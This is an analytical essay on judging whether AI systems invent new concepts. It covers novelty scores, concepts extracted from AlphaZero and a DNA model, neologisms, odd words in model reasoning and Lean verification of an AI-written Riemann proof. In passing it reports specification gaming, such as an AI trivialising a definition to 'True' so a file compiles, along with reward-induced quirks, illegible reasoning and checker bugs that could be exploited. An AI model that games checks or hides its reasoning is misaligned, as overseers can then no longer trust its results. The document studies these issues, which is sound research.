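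Gupta and Pruthi show that experts can give a good novelty rating to an already published idea. They don't show that AI systems copy more than people do, because they didn't put any human proposals through the same search. People who expect copying will also probably find more of it, and the source authors lowered four of the scores by two points or more.

Software often failed to find the papers that proposals had copied. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. A language model given both a proposal and its source recognised the match about 89% of the time. When models had to find the source with an academic search engine, GPT-4o succeeded 69% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 51%. The plagiarism checker Turnitin found none of the sources in a sample of 36. Current models would probably do better, but they would still have to find the right paper before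 they could compare it with the proposal.

### A survey of thousands of scientists

In a much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge hypotheses about their own research questions. They started with 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, with some in social science and chemistry. A language model extracted each paper's central puzzle, background and hypotheses. The researchers gave the puzzle and background to 26 models and asked them for new hypotheses. They then sent each paper's authors five of the models' hypotheses to rate from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to pursue them. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of those provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

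Nineteen of the 26 models were chat models, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other seven were reasoning models, including o1, o3 and DeepSeek R1. None is newer than 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the systems that proved theorems in autumn 2026.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. The current results support the claim about divergence only for chat models, which converged on similar ideas. Reasoning models produced hypotheses as varied as the human authors'. "Negate" refers to proposing that an expected effect is absent. The human authors did this in 0.8% of papers, compared with less than 0.4% for nearly every model. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors proposed no effect, no model did. The difference is real but has little to do with conceptual invention, because "A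 has no effect on B" needs only the concepts in "A affects B".

In the survey, scientists gave lower novelty ratings to hypotheses that resembled their own. On a similarity scale where 1 means essentially the same text, a rise of 0.1 went with a fall of about 0.3 points in novelty. So the rating partly measures distance from the rater's own ideas. Novelty also had little influence on which hypotheses scientists wanted to pursue. An extra point for novelty went with 0.12 more points of willingness to pursue a hypothesis, compared with 0.31 for an extra point for probability.

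The survey can't show whether AI or human hypotheses are more novel, because the scientists rated only AI hypotheses and knew that AI had generated them. When Bao and colleagues had language models rate both kinds, the models favoured the AI hypotheses. DeepSeek R1, for example, gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the human ones 6.20. An evaluator who replaced experts with such models could therefore get higher scores for the same AI ideas.

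Experts often disagree with one another too. In reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, Bao and colleagues found that independent reviewers ranked two papers the same way 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. These were general scores rather than novelty ratings, but they suggest that a few opinions are weak evidence that an idea is new.

### Scoring the text

A computer can at least apply the same rule to every idea. There are three common types of score.

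- N-gram novelty looks at sequences of n consecutive words and measures how many are missing from earlier text.
- Embedding distance uses a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the distance between the lists.
- Concept-set novelty uses a language model to list the concepts in each text. The score is the share of concepts that are on no earlier list.

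Bao and colleagues use this formula for n-gram novelty:

novelty = 1 − (number of different n-grams in both texts) / (number of different n-grams in either text)

Two texts with the same n-grams score 0, and two with none in common score 1.

The researchers tested n-gram novelty, embedding distance and several other scores on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses that a scientist had rated. The scores identified the more novel hypothesis about as often as guessing would. The researchers also trained a model on other scientists' ratings, and it was right 62 to 63% of the time. It could help an evaluator predict ratings, but it would also learn any flaws in them.

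N-gram novelty has a similar problem in fiction. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, collected 8,618 annotations from 26 professional writers, who judged expressions in passages by people and by AI. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it novel and thought it made sense both by itself and in context. The n-gram score measured how improbable the expression was, given the trillions of words in a model's training data. About 91% of the expressions in the top quarter by this score were not judged creative. About 25% of the creative expressions scored below average, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which is made of very ordinary phrases.

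The 91% figure makes the score look worse than it is. The writers marked only about 7% of all expressions as novel, so any method that selected a quarter of the text would have included mostly uncreative expressions. An increase of one standard deviation in the score roughly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative, but the score is still far too weak to use alone.

Embedding distance can be high even when the text expresses no idea. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and scores the average distance between their embeddings. For *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) wrote a simple program that chooses words by their embedding distances. It scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. GPT-5.4,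 the highest-scoring model, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers.

Text-based scores agree better with human ratings when novelty is easier to judge. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, studied AI agents that made up to ten attempts at a machine-learning competition. Three people graded 300 attempts by how different each was from the same agent's earlier ones. Concept-set novelty correlated with these grades at 0.51, and distance to the nearest earlier embedding correlated at 0.64. GPT-5 reached 0.73 when it applied the same grading rules as the people. Novelty was easier to judge here because there were few earlier attempts to compare, and many changes were routine, such as a new learning rate. In Bao and colleagues' survey, by contrast, the researchers had deliberately chosen hypotheses that differed from one another.

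Even in this setting, the method of calculating distance had a large effect. Bhushan and colleagues used the same embeddings to calculate distance from earlier attempts in four ways, and the correlation with the human grades ranged from −0.33 to 0.64. An evaluator who picked the worst method would have tended to rank the routine attempts as the most novel.

### A renamed idea and a new one

The unit distance problem provides a small example of how these scores can fail. Erdős kept the degree of the number system fixed and used more and larger primes, whereas OpenAI's model did the reverse. Suppose that the earlier literature consists of one sentence about the old strategy:

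"Keep the degree fixed and let the primes grow."

The table compares two new texts with it, using the formula above with two-word sequences. The first text restates the old strategy in made-up terms, such as "rank" for degree and "atoms" for primes. The second states the new strategy in plain words.

| New text | Strategy | Sequences in both texts | Sequences in either text | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
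| "Hold the rank constant while the atoms multiply." | Old | 0 | 15 | 1.0 |
| "Keep the primes fixed and let the degree grow." | New | 6 | 10 | 0.4 |

The renamed old idea gets the highest possible score, and the new idea gets less than half of that. A score that ignored word order would be zero for the new idea, because its sentence contains exactly the same words as the old one.

The result for concept sets depends on what the language model extracts as a concept. If it extracts single terms, it will list "degree" and "primes" from the plain sentence. Both are already known, so the new idea scores 0. If it extracts whole strategies, it will list "growing degree with fixed primes", which is on no earlier list, so the idea scores 1. The renamed idea scores 1 in both cases unless the model identifies what "rank" and "atoms" mean. An evaluator could therefore move the new idea from the bottom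 of the scale to the top by changing the extraction instructions.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Bhushan and colleagues tried two ways of matching concepts after extraction, one that required a concept to be entirely new and one that allowed for degrees of similarity. The correlation with human grades was 0.51 for the first and 0.54 for the second, so the choice of matching method made little difference on average. But both methods used the same extracted concepts. Bhushan and colleagues also cite research in which small changes to a prompt shifted automated creativity scores, and in which unusual style raised the scores more than unusual concepts did.

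Embeddings should handle synonyms better than n-grams do, but they aren't reliable either. Gupta and Pruthi also tried OpenScholar, a research tool that searches 45 million papers partly by using embeddings. Like Turnitin, it found none of the 36 disguised sources.

### What the scores are good for

Text scores are useful for finding likely copies. If a long document has very low n-gram novelty, much of its wording comes from earlier text, and a person can quickly check whether the ideas do too. Embeddings can narrow a large collection to a few similar documents that someone can read carefully. Bhushan and colleagues used an embedding search to find the human solutions nearest to each agent's solution, out of 877 to 3,747 per competition. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's approach was really different. By this measure the agents' solutions were more novel than those of human medal winners,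 but performed worse.

The choice of what to compare an idea with matters as much as the score. In the test of blending described earlier, Schapiro and colleagues found that one in five concepts invented by a model shared at least two invented properties with another model's answer. Comparing the concepts with human work alone would not reveal this overlap. Experts are better than text-based scores at catching ideas that make no sense, and their ratings are more informative if they search for sources first and see results as well as a proposal.

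None of these methods can establish that a system has invented a concept. If a search finds no match, the idea may be new, or an earlier version may use different words. Neither a rating nor a text score measures whether the idea helps with further problems, as an invented concept must. Si and colleagues' experiment came closer because it tested whether each idea worked, but it took about 100 hours per idea and tested each one only in the project it was meant for. To find out whether a concept is useful beyond its original project, someone has to give it to other people or systems and see what they can do with it.

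## Extracting a model's concepts and teaching them to people

A concept can shape what a system does without appearing in its output. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person, but it outputs only moves. It gives no explanation for experts to rate or to which text scores could be applied. If AlphaZero has concepts that people lack, they guide its choice of moves implicitly, and researchers have to look for them inside its neural network.

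McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many human chess concepts had formed in AlphaZero's network during training, although it had never seen a human game (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for concepts that only AlphaZero has and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

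### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues searched two layers, each of which produces 16,384 activations. They represent a concept as a direction, another list of the same length. To measure how strongly the concept is present, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. For example, if a layer produced only three numbers, a position with activations (4, 1, 2) would score 4 + 0 − 2 = 2 on the direction (1, 0, −1).

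Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so the method relies on AlphaZero's evaluations. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many continuations. The method takes the line AlphaZero rates highest and some that it rates clearly worse, then finds a direction that scores higher on the good line than on the bad ones at every step. It can also reverse the comparison to find a concept that the good line avoids. If several directions fit, the method chooses the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero.

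A good fit means little by itself, because one position provides far fewer comparisons than there are numbers in a layer. Some direction will nearly always fit, even if it means nothing in any other position. The researchers therefore used two filters.

The first test was whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, they collected prototypes, which were other positions where the direction also separated the good line from the bad. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Students trained on prototypes of a concept improved much more on the test prototypes than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more on random positions, so they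 seem to have learned good chess in general from the prototypes, as well as the concept.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues had already limited the search to positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because those positions probably involve something AlphaZero learned late in training. They then tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns in the network's activations, first on grandmasters' games and then on AlphaZero's own. Suppose a direction is (1, 1) and the human games contain only the pattern (1, 0). The best reconstruction is (1, 0), which leaves an error of 1. If AlphaZero's games also contain (0, 1), the reconstruction is exact. The researchers kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error, regardless of how many patterns they used in the reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the candidates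 that had passed the first filter, so of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 passed both.

This measure has the advantage of explicitly defining prior knowledge as what appears in the sample of grandmaster games. However, a player can know an idea but never have a chance to use it in those games. The two samples also differ only modestly. In one layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games vary in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%.

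### Teaching four grandmasters

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess. Each player worked on three or four concepts, 13 in all. They first attempted about four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared one. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are anonymous.

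| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper reports a 6-point gain for the fourth player, which would be right for 7 of 16. Scores rose on eight of the concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

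One puzzle shows what the players were supposed to learn. The grandmaster moved White's bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the natural square. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king less protected, so a few moves later White can give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

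Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept. They describe the concept loosely as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, and its elements are familiar to any strong player. Nobody can yet define it or teach it in words, so even if the grandmaster did learn it, it may have remained implicit, as a better sense of which moves to consider.

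The scores are also weak evidence that the players learned these particular concepts. Someone with a steady one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle would get five or more out of 12 about 16% of the time, so luck could easily explain the third player's improvement. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, and with those results the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. If it were 0.32, the average gain would still be more than twice the standard error, but this treats the 13 concepts as independent when only four people took part.

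The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. By the final test, each player had seen at least a dozen puzzles in which AlphaZero's answer was often a move people would find unnatural. A player could have improved simply by learning to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely for players who routinely look for non-obvious ideas. They may be right, but these players missed three-quarters of the moves at first.

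The researchers also taught the student network with random positions, which is a suitable control, but they didn't repeat this with people. A control would be possible even with four grandmasters if each studied half of the concepts and took the final test on all of them. Any improvement on the unstudied half would then measure practice, and any extra improvement on the studied half would be evidence of learning a concept.

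### Training a new word

Teaching by example leaves a concept without a name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed coining words for machine concepts, and *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments based on that proposal. The researchers added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and adjusted only the numbers in that word's embedding until a request using the word produced the behaviour shown in a set of examples.

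The researchers trained one new word on answers that were deliberately wrong, then asked Gemma what the word meant. Gemma had been given no description of the behaviour, but it replied that such answers showed "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". This is a form of the "explicit concept" described earlier, since the model can use the word in a sentence and roughly explain what it means.

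A model can make up an explanation, so Hewitt and colleagues checked each one by putting it into the request in place of the new word. If the explanation is good, the model should behave the same way. They tested seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or answering in one sentence. Gemini, a stronger model, had compiled the explanations from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples, and the explanations closed 83%.

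An explanation can pass this check even if it describes something else. The explanation for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, meaning that the judge rated the resulting answers as even more wrong than the examples. But the explanation was an instruction to consider replying with a random word or string of characters, which isn't what people mean by an incorrect answer. Showing that two phrases have a similar effect on one measure doesn't establish that they have the same meaning.

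Ordinary words can also have meanings for a model that people wouldn't guess. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word trained on one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash had never been trained on the new word, but the same request cut its median length from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An overseer could therefore misunderstand a concept even when a model explains it in familiar words.

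The experimenters chose the behaviours, and most already had names in English. The closest to an unfamiliar concept was an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a given reference answer, which people can't recognise by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with a new word, compared with 28% when it had five examples in its prompt. So the method can attach a word to a pattern that people can't see, but someone has to find the pattern first and collect examples of it.

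### A signal for Alzheimer's disease

Scientific models are a promising place to look for unknown patterns because they learn from measurements as well as from human writing. One example is Pleiades, a model of human DNA from the company Prima Mente. It learned from DNA sequences and from methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active, and Prima Mente had used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, investigated how Pleiades did this and published the results in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* in January 2026.

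Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large fixed set. They then traced which features affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate.

To test the idea without Pleiades, they built a simple statistical model that used only fragment lengths. They kept 11 of 2,478 candidate measurements that were consistently useful in repeated samples of the training data, which came from 81 people. They then tested the model on 25 people from a separate study and compared it with similar models built on signals from earlier research. The table shows AUC scores, for which guessing gives 0.5.

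| Measurements | AUC in the separate study | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance, but the test included only 25 people, and the intervals overlap too much to show that it did better than methylation. The combined model scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's disease dataset, which suggests that the signal isn't common to all diseases of this kind. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Larger tests were under way.

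If the discovery holds up, it is a new link between existing concepts. Cancer researchers already used fragment length to detect tumours, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's. The discovery is therefore a valuable kind of recombination, in the sense used here. In effect, the model helped the researchers choose which of many biological signals to test.

The nine features also show how a method can distort what it finds. When the researchers plotted the activations, the fragment lengths lay along a single U-shaped curve, with distinctive points near lengths that biologists already knew. One was 167 base pairs, the length of DNA associated with one of the protein spools it winds around. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into straight directions, so it had split one curved concept into nine features. Goodfire could reassemble them because all nine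 matched a quantity that people already measured. If the concept had been unknown, its researchers might have seen only nine puzzling features.

AlphaZero's concepts may have similar problems. Schut and colleagues looked for straight directions with few non-zero entries, and assumed that a single concept explained each plan. They note that they could have missed concepts with a more complicated form and plans that depend on several concepts. Such a search can reveal a concept that never appears in the model's output, but if it finds nothing, the model may still have concepts that the method can't represent.

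### Strange words in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of the words are odd. Researchers who have traced unusual words have mostly found causes more ordinary than a new concept, though a new word could be a sign of one.

One cause is a quirk in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Only 2.5% of answers used that personality, but they contained two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin". These words appeared in final answers, but the same kind of reward could affect a model's written reasoning.

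A habit that looks like a model's own discovery can also come from its training data. Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step, and some researchers had taken this as a sign that reinforcement learning teaches them to reflect. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word through the training of several open models. In OLMo-3, it appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the first stage of training, and 4.03 times after a later stage whose data included written reasoning. The paper also covers 18 cases of reinforcement learning on models that rarely or never used the word. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed close to absent in 17 of the 18. Most models that used the word had therefore probably picked it up from training data.

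Some strange text in a model's reasoning may come from the computers that run the model. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that models such as DeepSeek's R1 often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, then gave a coherent answer. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a repeat of the R1 experiment in which only the hosting company changed. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original experiment, 29.4% of the examples scored above 7, but in the repeat none scored above 5.

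Training can still make reasoning harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small models on school mathematics problems in two ways, by having them imitate written solutions and by rewarding only correct final answers. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. For two of the three models, the reasoning was harder to follow after training on rewards. Copies trained separately from the same starting point were also worse at following one another's reasoning, which suggests that each had drifted in its own way. Rewards did not make reasoning harder to follow in the third model, which could already solve many of the problems.

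This measures legibility, and text can be hard to follow because it is muddled. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, a model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Text can also be hard to follow because it uses odd shorthand for familiar ideas. Sullivan and Koller quote a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which just means that only owners can merge.

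Counting words can't establish whether a model has invented a concept, even when the words start with no meaning. In *Thinking Without Words* (2026), a model learned to reason in up to 512 made-up symbols. After reinforcement learning, it used a few symbols very often and most of them rarely, much as people use words. The paper suggests that the common symbols stand for concepts that come up often, but a model could also favour some symbols without giving them consistent meanings. A new concept could also appear in familiar vocabulary. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a distinct "language of reasoning" that a model developed during training, but the most typical words of that language include "let", "step" and "solve".

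Replacing a strange word with a paraphrase would be more informative than deleting the illegible passages. If a short, plain paraphrase works as well as the word on new problems, the word is probably a new label for an old idea. If only a long paraphrase works, the word may stand for a useful abstraction, and researchers could then check whether anybody had described it before. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose's finding that models do considerably worse when the illegible passages are removed. This suggests that the passages help the model, but they would also help if they were only shorthand for ordinary steps.

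## Checking a result by computer without understanding it

The easiest case for an overseer is a claim stated in familiar terms whose proof uses concepts the overseer lacks. The mutilated chessboard problem is a small example. The claim mentions only squares and dominoes, and the colours appear only in the proof. If a computer has checked every step, someone who has never thought of colouring the squares can still rely on the conclusion.

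This works because a definition can always be replaced by what it stands for, and it adds no theorems that can be stated without it. A definition made along the way therefore can't help anyone prove something false about dominoes. If an AI system defines something badly in the middle of a proof, either the steps that need the definition fail or the proof doesn't need it. So the vacuous definitions that critics found in the Riemann archive don't undermine the theorem. An overseer only has to read the final statement, the definitions it depends on, and the list of axioms.

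A program checks the rest. Every proof in Lean must pass a check by the kernel, a small central component, as Joachim Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026). People and AI systems write proofs using much larger software, but bugs in that software don't matter much because the kernel rechecks whatever it produces.

### How people checked the Riemann proof

Eight days before Alpöge released the proof, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. They appeared on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four.

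1. Is the formal statement right? The statement comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described it, so the wording wasn't chosen to suit the proof.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported file.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Somewhere in 17 million lines, a redefined symbol could give a theorem with the right name an easier meaning. Community members wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matches the theorem in the archive.
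4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so malicious code could in theory interfere with a check. The export contains only data, which prevents this.

The axioms need a separate check, because anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection without a rule for picking it. The third makes equivalent objects equal, just as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

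Michael Rubinstein repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo. He scanned the source files for unproved assumptions, compiled all 175,187 files, listed the axioms and replayed every file through Lean's kernel. A separately written checker, nanoda, then accepted the 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations that the results depend on.

It helps to use several checkers because any one of them may have a bug. If each of three checkers has a 1 in 100 chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their faults are unrelated, the chance that all three accept it is one in a million. But the checkers implement the same logic, so their faults may well be related. AI models also found a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, although Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked to. He responded to the bugs by writing con-leche,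 a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. The version shipped with Lean could not check the Riemann proof because it didn't support one of the constructions used, but a newer version accepted it.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the company's AI helped check the company's proof. This would be a serious weakness if outsiders had to take their word for the results, but both published instructions for repeating the work. Con-leche runs in less than four minutes on a machine with 64 processor threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory.

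### The 24 lines that people had to read

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statements for the five theorems in the release, which include the generalised hypothesis. The list of axioms brings the total to 24, or about one line for every 700,000 in the archive. The Riemann hypothesis itself takes up two of them. In ordinary notation, it reads as follows for every complex number s:

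If ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The negative even numbers are the trivial zeros, which the hypothesis has always excluded. The formal statement also excludes 1 because of a quirk of Lean. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. As a result, Mathlib's zeta function has an arbitrary value of about −0.977 at 1. Loeffler's first version of the statement didn't exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Since the value isn't 0, the exclusion makes no difference.

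The 24 lines are short because they rely on definitions elsewhere. Sutherland's exported file of the five statements, with the material they draw on from Lean and Mathlib, has 51,692 declarations. Nobody rereads all of those for each new proof. Readers trust Mathlib because many people have worked on it and use it. It has over 100,000 definitions, nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors, according to Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Using a definition tests it well, because familiar theorems tend to become unprovable if it is wrong. For example, Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. The Riemann hypothesis was therefore an unusually favourable case, because people had defined and tested everything in the statement before the proof existed.

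### When a checked statement means something else

The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Suppose someone states it in Lean like this, with p and q as natural numbers:

- Definition: gap(p, q) = (p − q)²
- Claim: there are infinitely many pairs of different primes p and q with gap(p, q) ≤ 4.

In ordinary arithmetic, this is the conjecture, apart from the harmless extra pair 2 and 3. But in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 101 is 0 and gap(3, 101) is 0 instead of 9,604. We can then prove the claim just by pairing 3 with every larger prime. The kernel would rightly accept this proof, and a reader who trusted the definition would think that a famous problem had been solved. Computing gap(3, 101) in Lean would expose the mistake.

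This example is invented, but *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of mathematical statements in Lean, lists this kind of subtraction as a known cause of wrong statements, along with missing brackets and omitted assumptions. Sometimes the published problem was wrong, so even a perfect translation would have the wrong meaning.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because the computer will accept a proof of the easy statement but not of the false one. Buzzard gives an example of a false statement, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude 0, so that 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a statement that became too easy. A congruent number is a whole number that is the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are all fractions or whole numbers. An AI translation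 of a mathematics article into Lean defined "congruent number" as "True", which made every number congruent, yet the file compiled. After the researchers told the system not to trivialise definitions, it defined the term correctly but left out the theorem.

Readers can also assume that a Lean file proves more than it does. Buzzard estimates in a post on Xena that 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw Lean code attached to a paper could easily have thought that a computer had checked the main result. The checks are still valuable. Authors have retracted three of the October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean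 code.

A written proof can also differ from the Lean proof that accompanies it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found such a mismatch in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The mismatch matters a lot to readers who hope to learn the argument from the paper, though little to those who only want to use the theorem.

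The protection weakens as more of the statement rests on new definitions. The company Axiom Math used AI agents to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against some errors. If the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described another group, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false, so no proof should exist. But if a definition were loose enough to cover groups it shouldn't, the theorem would be easier to prove and the computer would still accept the proof.

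### Does anyone need to understand the proof?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. They accept that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. But a mathematician can in principle work through a human proof without taking anyone's word for it, and learn ideas from it to share with others.

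The Lean archive meets part of this demand. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check, which arguably requires less trust than citing a long human proof that only a few specialists have read. But rerunning it doesn't explain why the zeros lie on the line. Checking the proof took about a day, yet Rubinstein's reading guide, written with the help of three AI systems, shows how much was still unexplained two days after the release. The 265-page guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 other hypotheses in classical terms and proves none of them outright.

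In September, before the Riemann proof, twenty-five Fields medallists had raised the issue of understanding in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers will break this process.

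Others care more about certainty. Hales values mathematics above all for its reliability "in support of science and civilization". In one of the *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He points out that mathematicians already cite theorems they don't fully understand, and sees no reason not to build on verified machine proofs too. In the other response, Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal but notes that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers.

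Hales and Nguyen seem to be right about people who only need to use a result. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is guaranteed to be correct if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. A programmer can now rely on that guarantee without knowing why the hypothesis is true. The medallists' concern applies to someone who wants to extend the proof to other functions, or to know which of its assumptions are unnecessary, because that person needs the ideas in it. Overseers are often in the programmer's position, but only when the theorem settles exactly the question they have.

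### Which safety claims a computer could check

Claims about software are the best candidates for this kind of checking. An AI system might write a sorting program using data structures that no programmer recognises. If a proof shows that the program meets its specification, a person has to read only the specification. The specification should require that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If it requires only the order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

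*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that wrong specifications can be as dangerous as bugs in the code. Its example is seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof of correctness, whose developers had to revise the specification extensively to match the behaviour they intended. A proof can also describe a model that differs from the real system. According to Lean's website, Amazon Web Services proves security properties of a Lean model of Cedar, its language for specifying who may access what, and then tests the production software against the model. The evidence that the software customers use matches the model therefore comes from tests.

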